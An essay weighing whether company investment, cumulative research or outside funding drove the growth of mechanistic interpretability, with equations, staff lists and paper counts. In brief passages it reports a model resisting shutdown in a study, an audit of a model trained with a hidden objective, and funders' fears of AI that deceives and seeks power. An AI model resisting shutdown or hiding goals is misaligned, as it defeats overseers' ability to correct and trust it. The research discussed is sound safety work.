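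Casper was more troubled by how Anthropic presented its results. He called the experiments brilliant, but thought they relied on hand-picked examples and didn't show that sparse autoencoders could compete with existing methods at practical tasks. He wrote that Anthropic didn't put its work through peer review, yet the company and its employees promoted each new paper in much the same terms. A New York Times article came out alongside this paper, and it seemed to him that Anthropic had arranged it. He was starting to wonder how much of the team's agenda was better explained by "safety washing", or research done to look responsible, than by practical safety work.

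Casper also thought that the publicity had misled people in politics, and cited a policy memo that treated interpretability as a solved problem. Cody Rushing took him to mean a statement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rushing replied that Anthropic had been clear that the problem was far from solved, and blamed the firm for the error. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, agreed and accused the firm of lying to governments rather than falling for Anthropic's hype. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, but still expected that sweeping claims, such as that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, contributed to the misunderstanding.

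Another commenter, Chris_Leong, defended both the research and the publicity. He thought it important to know whether the method worked on larger models, and pointed out that independent researchers "can't run the scaling experiment". He added that eye-catching results help build excitement about interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sided more with Casper. He thought other people had systematically overrated the team's work, which seemed to him especially bad in a field that aims to test for subtle and dangerous failures.

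Greenblatt and Chris_Leong disagreed about whether the excitement was healthy, but both thought Anthropic's papers generated it. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that company publicity attracted attention. Neither estimated how many people or how much money that attention brought into the field.

When Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote their essay, there was already some evidence that interpretability was useful in practice. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss this result. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Anthropic designed the test and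 the mix of methods makes it hard to tell how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

Later evidence is mixed too. Barez and colleagues describe promising uses for editing, steering and monitoring models, but report that current mechanistic tools don't clearly help AI agents that investigate other models. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore went too far when they called the returns "roughly nonexistent". Casper's demand for methods that beat simpler alternatives has been only partly met. Barez and colleagues also warn that heavy investment in mechanistic interpretability could delay safeguards that work on a model's behaviour. They treat this as a long-term risk, and false confidence from incomplete analysis as a current one.

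## The case that researchers building on each other's work drove it

The argument that cumulative research drove interpretability's growth starts from the fact that anyone can use a published method, while a salary pays for only one researcher's time. A researcher with a working technique, a free software library and a tutorial can get a result with much less effort than someone with none of them, and that result then helps the next person. As these results accumulate, the field should speed up regardless of who funds it.

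According to this argument, if Anthropic had hired nobody in 2021, other people would have reached similar results somewhat later, starting from the same earlier work. This is compatible with companies having contributed. The argument would be weaker if published tools had gone unused or if researchers had kept starting from scratch.

### An equation for research

Growth economists have an equation that makes the argument more exact. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed an earlier model because its predictions about the scale of research didn't fit the evidence from industrialised economies. For a research field, the equation is:

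new ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- L is the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of ideas, which here means the findings, methods and tools that the field already has.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling them adds only about 41%, because people duplicate each other's work.
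- φ measures how past work affects present work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder, for instance because the easy discoveries have gone.

Company investment mostly raises L, the number of researchers, while cumulative research works through A, the stock of ideas. One reason to expect a positive φ, meaning that existing ideas make new ones easier to find, is that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, as Jones notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. For example, a probe can show that a model holds some information, and it can be combined with an experiment that alters the activations to show whether the model uses that information. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, although most will be useless.

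Increasing returns require λ + φ to be above 1, so a positive φ isn't enough. Doubling both L and A multiplies new ideas by 2^(λ + φ). With λ at 0.7, that is a factor of 2.3 if φ is 0.5, but only 1.7 if φ is 0.1, even though past work still helps.

The equation also limits the claim that a field speeds up regardless of who funds it. Suppose the number of researchers, L, stays constant and φ is 0.5. Once the stock of ideas has quadrupled, researchers produce twice as many new ideas a year as they did at the start, so the stock's percentage growth rate has halved. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, assumes that φ is below 1, in which case steady percentage growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers, and someone has to fund them.

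Supporters of the argument could reply that good work also attracts new people to a field, as well as helping those already there. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) adapted a model of epidemics to describe this kind of recruitment. Active researchers pass on their interest to outsiders, who become apprentices, then publish and teach others, and eventually move on. In a model like this, a field grows when each active researcher brings in more than one newcomer on average, and a good tutorial could plausibly raise that number.

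The model fitted the growth of six fields, including research on prions and bird flu, very well. But it has five adjustable rates and four adjustable starting values, and it can produce anything from an S-shaped curve to a nearly straight line, so the close fit isn't strong evidence that contagion caused the growth.

### Why the growth curve can't settle it

Three imaginary fields each have a stock of ideas that grows at 40% a year, compounded continuously. Under the equation, the stock of ideas grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the number of researchers in the long run.

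| Field | λ | φ | Growth in researchers | Growth in ideas | Effect of doubling researchers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% more new ideas |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 100% more new ideas |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 32% more new ideas |

Field A gets no help from past work and grows only by hiring. Fields B and C hire half as fast, and past work makes up the difference. Someone who counted only discoveries couldn't tell the three apart. Counting researchers as well would identify field A, but B and C would still look identical, even though doubling the research staff would add about three times as much output in B as in C.

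Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that steady exponential growth reveals the ratio λ/(1 − φ) but not λ or φ separately. The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1, so if ideas steadily grew faster than researchers, the field would have increasing returns. But the ratio would not show whether those returns came mostly from people or from past work. A sudden change in staffing would be more informative, because L would jump while A stayed the same.

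Real data are worse than the data in the table. Even with very simple random noise, the equation needs at least four measurements of the stock of ideas, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that stock in interpretability. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. They also warn that in a new field a narrow count of researchers can grow far faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Counting only people who call their work mechanistic would therefore make L appear to grow rapidly, and would make growth in research effort seem less productive than a broader count would.

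Estimates of φ from other fields vary too much to apply to interpretability. Jones puts it at about 0.8 for computer chips, where keeping density growing at 35% a year took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, he gets about −2, assuming that λ is 1. So past work helped chip designers a good deal but seems to have made further progress harder in the wider economy, and interpretability could resemble either case.

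Some evidence suggests that larger fields produce at most slightly more papers per author. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared hundreds of subfields by their numbers of authors and papers. They estimated that a subfield with twice as many authors has 2.05 times as many papers in physics, 2.11 times in mathematics and 2.01 times in economics. This small advantage disappeared when they counted each author once for every paper that author wrote, and the figures fell to 1.84, 1.95 and 1.93.

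These results cast doubt on the idea that a field speeds up automatically once it is big enough, though papers are a poor proxy for ideas, and comparing large and small subfields isn't the same as watching one grow. Bettencourt and colleagues found increasing returns in some of the six fields they studied and decreasing returns in others. Fields sometimes switched between the two, which they connect with major shifts in funding or with scientific breakthroughs, so here too money and ideas can produce the same pattern.

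### Language researchers before 2020

History may help more than curves here, because it can show whether there was much to build on before the companies had large teams. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the study of language models' internals to 2016, when researchers began to publish close analyses of how networks represent the structure of language. Most of these networks were recurrent, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

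They worked on much the same objects as interpretability researchers do today:

- **Attention.** In 2019, several groups found that attention in BERT tracked grammatical structure, and there was causal as well as correlational evidence for this. Others showed in the same year that attention patterns have limits as explanations of what a model is doing.
- **Neurons.** From 2017, researchers linked single neurons to sentiment, grammar, bias and particular strings of text. Many of them checked their findings by intervening on the network.
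- **Probes.** Many early studies found that a network's lower layers represent local features of the text. Then critics noticed that, without careful design, probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes.

The idea that one neuron can have several unrelated meanings is older still. Sharkey and colleagues cite observations of such neurons in artificial networks from 2015 onwards, and theoretical work from 1981 suggesting that a network's representations need not correspond to its individual neurons. Anthropic's 2022 experiments with tiny networks therefore explained something researchers had already observed.

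Activation patching has a similar history. Vig, Geiger and their colleagues were using it two years before ROME, the 2022 paper that Nanda's guide credited with it. ROME came from the group of David Bau, who is now at Northeastern University. Nanda gave Wiblin an example of the technique in which a researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but makes one part of the model compute as though the question were about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part probably holds the relevant knowledge.

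Bau's group used the technique in work on editing what a model knows. They edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when asked for directions to the tower, it described how to reach Rome by train. Later researchers found that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda attributes this to the edit drowning out the old fact instead of replacing it.

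Nanda still thinks the paper advanced the field's understanding of causal experiments. This work is an ordinary example of cumulative research, in which one group had the technique, another found a use for it, and others discovered what was wrong with the result. He doesn't mention Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI in his account of it.

### Complaints of reinvention

By 2023, some language researchers were complaining in public that newcomers ignored this earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their posts. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, welcomed a paper on controlling models through their internal representations but said it didn't engage with about five years of earlier research. That paper came from Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, so the complaints weren't only about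 companies or circuits enthusiasts. Hendrycks later became one of mechanistic interpretability's harshest critics.

The two groups had little contact. Until mid-2023 the newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publishing at all, because they feared a better understanding of models would speed up dangerous capabilities. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, about when Anthropic's team started publishing. Many language researchers didn't know the newer community existed.

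The complaints seem largely justified, but some of the newcomers' work was original. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, the units that carry information between words, if the heads behaved predictably. Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that it excited the older community too. They also consider the circuits approach crucial and novel in image recognition, where it began. In language research, however, the newcomers were continuing an existing field without knowing it.

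This is a problem for the argument from cumulative research. The older literature shows that people outside the companies had many of the important ideas first, and that some version of the field would probably exist without company teams. But researchers can't build on papers they haven't read, so the newer community's rapid growth can't owe much to the parts of the literature it had missed. In the equation, a newcomer who reinvents probing adds to L and contributes almost nothing to A, which corresponds to a low λ.

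Some of the new effort went into rediscovering published results, which is just as much a problem for the view that company investment sped up discovery.

Contact between mechanistic researchers and established language researchers has improved. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel in 2023, and established language researchers now often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings. Mechanistic researchers also submit more work to general machine learning conferences, although Nanda conceded on the 2023 panel that they were still neglecting specialist language conferences. One deterrent was an ACL preprint policy, which the association has since changed.

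Decent evidence also suggests that researchers use each other's findings. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people who work on language processing. Interpretability and analysis research had given ideas to 91% of those who worked on the subject and to 60% of those who didn't. Most respondents thought that without this research, progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible.

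*From Insights to Actions* recruited respondents partly through its authors' own networks, so its sample may view interpretability more favorably than the profession does. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did, possibly because outsiders mostly see the field's best papers.

### Who made the shared tools

TransformerLens is probably the clearest example of a tool that made later research easier. This free software library loads a language model, runs text through it and returns the model's activations along with its output. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, the same analysis code will work on a different model if the user changes the model's name. This convenience makes the library's own code harder to read.

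In *Transformer Lens*, an introduction to the TransformerLens library, Nanda says he wrote the library because he was very frustrated with the open-source software he found when he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried independent research. It included good tools for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. He also wanted people to be able to enter the field without a job at a company that had its own software, and he pointed out that a small model and a Colab notebook, which runs in a web browser, were enough for many important open problems.

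TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists research that used the library. It includes the 2023 study in which Nanda and four co-authors examined the small network that had learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms.

One objection is that company staff made much of this infrastructure, so cumulative research is just an indirect form of company investment. For TransformerLens, that is about half right. Nanda wasn't working for any of the three companies when he wrote it, but he says Garcon, Anthropic's in-house tool, heavily inspired its core features. He credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for Garcon. Anthropic had therefore paid for much of the design. Other people later took over the maintenance. Joseph Bloom, who was at Decode Research by January 2025, maintained an earlier release, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain TransformerLens now.

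The teaching also came only partly from the companies. Anthropic staff made the 2021 exercises and videos, but Nanda wrote much of his material for newcomers before he joined Google DeepMind. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. It is a separate programme with charitable support, although Nanda has mentored many of its trainees while at Google DeepMind.

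The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, in effect a long list of open problems, had the least involvement from the three companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Of its 29 authors, six worked at Apollo, nine at universities and none at OpenAI. Five came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but one of them did the work before joining Anthropic. Saunders and McGrath also had experience from earlier jobs at the companies.

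A tool makes the next result easier to produce whoever paid for it, so company origins don't refute the argument. But they weaken the claim that the field would have grown as fast whoever was paying. Both the library and some of the first exercises drew on Anthropic's early work, and it isn't obvious who else would have produced them in 2021 or 2022.

Investment alone, however, is a poor explanation of why TransformerLens mattered. Jones uses spreadsheet software to illustrate what is special about ideas, because once somebody has written the code, a million people can use it. Garcon could do little for outsiders while it ran only inside Anthropic. Its design began to help them after an employee left and wrote TransformerLens, a public version, so his departure may have done more for the field than his staying would have.

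Nanda also told Wiblin that people outside a big lab could easily use open models to do research like his team's study of apparent self-preservation, and that "this didn't need to be us". The team had traced this behavior to ambiguous instructions just by reading the model's written reasoning and rewording its prompt. When the prompt made clear that allowing a shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the model's resistance fell to zero.

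## The case that outside demand and funding drove both

Company hiring and independent interpretability research grew over the same years, as they would if the companies drove the field or if something else raised both. Suppose that for every unit of concern about AI, companies employ 20 interpretability researchers and outsiders write 50 papers. As concern rises from 1 unit to 3, company staff rises from 20 to 60 and outside papers rise from 50 to 150. Staff and papers grow in proportion, yet if the companies dismissed all 60 researchers, outsiders would still write 150 papers.

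Concern is a common cause in this made-up example. If the real field has one too, the fact that hiring and papers grew together can't show that either caused the other. A real common cause would have to come before the growth it explains and affect both the companies and everyone else. The main candidates are capable language models, open-weight models, and charitable funding and the training programmes it pays for.

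The companies built many of the language models, so this demand doesn't come entirely from outside them. But OpenAI didn't build GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, as part of its interpretability research. Anyone it drew into the field might have come even if OpenAI had had no interpretability team, so GPT-3 counts as an outside cause in this argument.

### Capable language models

In 2020 machine learning research still focused mostly on computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the ACL's language conferences. As excitement about GPT-3 and its successors grew, many researchers moved to language. Olah's group made the same move in 2021, from image networks at OpenAI to transformers at Anthropic. One outside change therefore caused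 both a company team and independent researchers to change direction at about the same time.

Research on language models' internals also grew before Anthropic existed. That early growth coincided with the arrival of transformers, which quickly topped the rankings on standard language tasks and made many people want to know how they worked. This is decent evidence that better models can expand interpretability research without a large company team at its centre.

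Anthropic published its first interpretability paper almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and charities were already funding this kind of research. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the field's growth, though it could easily have sped it up by giving the public much more reason to care about the research.

### Open-weight models

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights and activations, but most commercial services return only its output, so researchers outside the companies need models they can download. In 2021, for example, OpenAI sold a service that let customers adjust its larger models but not inspect their weights or activations.

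Some models and code were available early. In late 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as public language models that applicants could use. Researchers studying image models had InceptionV1, and the circuits articles on Distill linked to code notebooks that reproduced their results. Evan Murphy, who commented on the request, was using the notebooks to repeat some of the work, although they took him longer to find than he had expected.

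Open-weight models helped outsiders enter the field, but they are a weak explanation for the growth of both company teams and outside research. Anthropic could study its own models whether or not anyone released others, so open weights don't explain why it hired interpretability researchers. If open weights were the main influence, outside research should have grown faster than company teams, but the two grew at a similar pace. The timing also fits poorly, because outsiders could already download GPT-2 in 2019, well before most of the field's growth.

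They have become more useful since then. The investment firm Sequoia Capital says in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, that sparse autoencoders now work even on models with 671 billion parameters. That is the size of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google DeepMind has also released ready-made feature sets for its open models. Researchers no longer need a job at one of the three companies to study a large model, but they still depend on some company to release it.

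### Grants and training programmes

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, which covered interpretability and three other subjects, is the best-documented early offer of funding. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, whether they worked at a university, at a company or independently. Proposals were due in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released.

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the call because they worried that AI systems more capable than people might pursue power in ways nobody intended, until people lost most or all of their influence over the future. Applicants had to explain how their projects would make this less likely or help prevent the training failures that could lead to it.

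Other charities also funded mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute alongside Open Philanthropy, and put the grants in the millions of dollars without giving a total. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to cover research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. That is about $370,000 a year for the whole group, roughly the salary Anthropic advertised for one interpretability manager. Charities couldn't have matched the companies' teams at those salaries, but they could support students and independent researchers.

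Training programmes probably did more to increase the headcount. MATS has brought in newcomers since 2021, with support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. Redwood Research, a non-profit, was taking applications for a mechanistic interpretability programme in Berkeley in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. A total for all such programmes is hard to find, but MATS says Nanda alone has mentored about 50 of its alumni. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the entire field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Some of those alumni may have come later or left the field, but a few mentors could clearly change the size of a field this small.

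Students also wanted to do this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that people who hadn't yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. They add that many elite universities have student societies where members discuss mechanistic interpretability and the risk of human extinction over free meals.

Most of this money and training went to people outside the companies, so it doesn't directly explain company hiring, but the fear behind it might. When Amodei explained in 2025 why Anthropic wanted to see inside its models, one of his main worries was that AI systems would learn to deceive people and seek power. Beckstead and Bergal had described almost the same danger four years earlier. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a better candidate for a common cause than the grants, because it came early enough and motivated both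 the funders and the companies.

### Goodfire and private investors

Private investors came later, with much more money. Goodfire raised $7 million about six months before its $50 million round in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). It raised another $150 million in February 2026, for a total of $207 million.

One frontier company, Anthropic, did invest in Goodfire's April 2025 round, but the sum was small. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the round, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led. Amodei wrote that same month that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Information, puts Anthropic's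 investment at $1 million, which is 2% of the round, and says it was the company's first direct investment in another start-up. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the 2026 round, doesn't name Anthropic as an investor.

Anthropic's approval may have helped Goodfire more than its money did. In Goodfire's 2025 announcement, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, and Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures praised a team "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind". All the named investors except Anthropic came from outside the three companies, but they were attracted partly by experience that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid for.

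The investors' reasons had less to do with catastrophe than the charities' did. Das talked about helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. Goodfire has also worked on biology, including a DNA model from the Arc Institute. It says it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining another organisation's model, and it also claims to have halved a language model's rate of invented answers. These are Goodfire's claims about its own products, but they show that investors had a commercial use in mind.

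This money came too late to explain how the field had grown to hundreds of people by 2025, though it may explain some of the growth since.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 look more like the result of a common cause. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying the start-up for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. The companies did not reach a deal because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

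In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though they also plan to publish findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the pressure on OpenAI at the time, including a lawsuit from California and promises OpenAI had made under a White House accord. Accidents and politics had increased OpenAI's demand for interpretability and given Goodfire more work, so both could have grown without either causing the other's growth.

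Even here, the influence of the companies' earlier research is hard to rule out. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work during the talks. Cammarata had started working on interpretability at OpenAI.

### Why circuits rather than probes

Outside demand explains the field's timing and size fairly well, but its direction less well. A student who wanted to understand GPT-3 could have trained probes or studied its attention patterns, as language researchers had done for years. Capable models were better subjects for every kind of interpretability research, but much of the growth came from the newer mechanistic community.

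Academic institutions don't seem to have driven the rise of mechanistic interpretability. Amodei complains of "substantial cultural resistance" to it in universities, and mentions secondhand reports that ICML rejected a very popular workshop for what looked like a pretextual reason. Such resistance would be surprising if academic fashion had driven the growth.

A better reply is that funders directed money to interpretability because they feared catastrophe. *Interpretability* (posted online by Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), a section of Open Philanthropy's call, explains the reasoning. Developers can test for problems they expect, and probably fix them with human feedback, but they can't test for problems nobody has thought of. A sufficiently capable model might behave well during training and then pursue different goals once it could tell that training was over. Testing its behaviour wouldn't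 reveal this, but reading its internal computations might.

That worry is a reason to favour some methods over others. The call was for research that turned a network's parameters into algorithms people could understand, without assuming in advance which computations were there. An ordinary probe doesn't qualify, because a researcher has to decide what to look for before training it. Saliency maps don't qualify either, because they don't reveal an algorithm. Applicants who wanted to reverse-engineer a small piece of a network rigorously had a much better chance, and the stated preference was for this over a loose account of a whole network.

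Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a similar reason in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He was very scared of powerful AI deliberately doing something destructive, and doubted that such an act would surprise people who had a reasonably complete explanation of how the network was thinking.

But worry about AI risk doesn't by itself lead to research on circuits. The same call offered money for measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful, none of which required reverse-engineering a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that people who worry about catastrophic AI risk also dispute the value of mechanistic interpretability. A funder needed some reason to believe that mechanistic interpretability could work.

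Much of that reason came from company research. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part of the call himself, as Bergal and Beckstead disclosed when they posted it. He expected the best proposals to resemble the circuits work, though he was open to other ideas, and he supported the approach with results from OpenAI:

- Researchers had reverse-engineered a curve-detecting circuit with about 50,000 parameters.
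- They understood about 30% of InceptionV1, counting by neurons.
- In CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, they had found neurons related to race, religion, mental health and pregnancy. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, which is the sort of problem that a developer might not think to test for.

Christiano was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah a lot of the credit, but he also saw that the evidence was thin. When researchers switched off the curve neurons in InceptionV1, its accuracy fell by 3.3%, and their handmade replacement recovered only half of the loss. He thought the result could be partly noise because the sample was small. He still considered this experiment the most exciting part of the circuits work and wanted someone to finish it.

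The companies helped shape the charities' preference for research on circuits. OpenAI had paid for the results that made circuits look promising, and a founder of Anthropic wrote the terms of the funding call for outsiders who wanted to continue that work. Funders probably supported safety research on models' internals because they feared catastrophe, but the call favoured circuits because of the work at OpenAI.

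It is less certain how much of this credit belongs to the companies rather than to Olah. He might have persuaded the same funders while working at a university, if one had given him the time and computing power. The money also went to people with other backgrounds. Geiger, who received the $737,000 grant, had helped introduce activation patching to neural networks in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

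## What counts of people and papers show

If company investment drove the field's growth, the three companies should employ a large share of its researchers. If cumulative research drove it, output should have grown faster than staff. Counts of people and papers can test both predictions only roughly, because nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers and people disagree about what an interpretability paper is.

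### Staff in 2025

The most detailed staff data come from a September 2025 list of 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research. They total 645 full-time-equivalent staff (a measure that counts two half-time people as one), or 620 without the organisations that have closed. The compiler gave each organisation a single label for its research area, and ten have the label "interpretability":

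| Organisation | Founded | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

Anthropic has 33% of these staff. That figure excludes 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, who are labelled differently. With them included, the three companies have 85 of 167 people, or 51%.

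Neither percentage is sound, mainly because each organisation has only one label. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability staff, although the company's alignment team has published more posts than its interpretability team. The 33% leaves out interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 51% includes everyone who works on safety at those companies. The same problem affects other organisations. Apollo Research is labelled "evals", meaning tests of AI models, although it compiled the 2025 review of the field's open problems. EleutherAI is labelled "LLM safety", but Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a set of sparse autoencoders from its interpretability team.

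The staff figures are also estimates. The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The figure of 30 for Google DeepMind is at the bottom of the range its safety team gave a year earlier, when the team was growing quickly.

The list's most serious gap is probably in universities. One commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety. The commenter suggested looking for more of them at Chinese institutes. The compiler agreed that the list undercounts such researchers. Only two of the ten interpretability organisations are university groups, with 17 staff between them.

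Small corrections to the list would change the shares substantially. Adding 50 missing academics would cut the three companies' share from 51% to 39%. If half of Anthropic's 40 people worked on other kinds of safety, its share of the interpretability staff would fall from 33% to 20%, and Goodfire would be the largest employer. The list is good evidence that the companies employed a substantial minority of the field's full-time staff, perhaps half, but it doesn't support a more precise estimate.

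It does allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's own estimate from April 2024 that it had 17 of about 50 full-time positions, or 34%. If the two estimates are comparable, Anthropic's share had hardly changed by September 2025, because its staff and everyone else's had both grown to about 2.4 times their earlier size.

Most of the growth elsewhere came from new organisations. Of the 82 interpretability staff outside Anthropic, 57 worked at the six organisations founded in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a blog post that traces the history of AI safety through 323 events, reports 24 new AI safety organisations of all kinds in 2024, a record, and 7 in 2025. According to the post, its records are fuller for recent years.

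These six began soon after Anthropic published its first major paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, so company publicity may have encouraged them. But they also began a year or two after ChatGPT's release, when investors were looking for AI start-ups, and founding dates alone can't separate the two causes.

The compiler also fitted a growth curve, in which technical safety staff increased by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The curve cannot show whether company teams grew before teams elsewhere, because the list has only one staff figure for each organisation. For Anthropic, the curve presumably includes 40 people in every year since 2021.

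### Three counts of papers

Counting papers avoids guessing who works where, but the results depend on the search term. The smallest count comes from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who found 3 Web of Science records for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Their search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" found only 5 for 2024.

The phrase misses relevant work in Web of Science, but in PubMed, a medical database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that it picked up unrelated papers about mechanisms in other sciences, such as a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of the disease. They also report that a search on 17 April 2025 returned 24 papers in all, which doesn't match the 35 for the three years. The upward trend is believable, but the individual numbers are too small and inconsistent to rely on heavily.

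Khanbayov and Kurban instead started from a fixed set of 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract keywords and merged different wordings of the same topic. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers appeared at three of the five conferences. They expect the number to reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

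Part of that rise came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 14,399 papers in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability's share of those papers still grew very fast, from 0.19% to 0.51%, a factor of 2.7.

Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the demand for this research to language models, and their figures allow a rough check. Papers with a language-model keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, a 3.9-fold increase. At that rate, mechanistic interpretability papers would have risen from 13 to about 51, but there were 100 in 2025. Language models could therefore easily explain half of the 2025 total. They could also explain the rest if interest in understanding models grew faster than the number of papers about them, but so could company publicity, better tools or a fashionable label.

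Other topics have also grown this fast. In Khanbayov and Kurban's table of ten fast-growing topics, eight grew faster than mechanistic interpretability between 2024 and 2025. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 22 to 97, and papers on video generation rose from 20 to 84. The table includes topics because they grew quickly, so it doesn't show how fast topics normally grow, but it does show that a topic can grow this much in a year without the help of Anthropic's interpretability team.

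*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the broadest of the three counts. Its search of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, covered sparse autoencoders and probing as well as mechanistic interpretability, and found about 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025. An earlier version of the search included the single word "interpretability", but that matched almost all of general machine learning.

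| Count | What it covers | Papers | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Journal and conference records with the phrase | 3 (2022) to 23 (2024) | 2.8 times |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Main papers at five conferences with the keyword | 13 (2023) to 100 (2025) | 2.8 times |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | Preprints on the phrase, sparse autoencoders or probing | 34 (2020) to 657 (2025) | 1.8 times |

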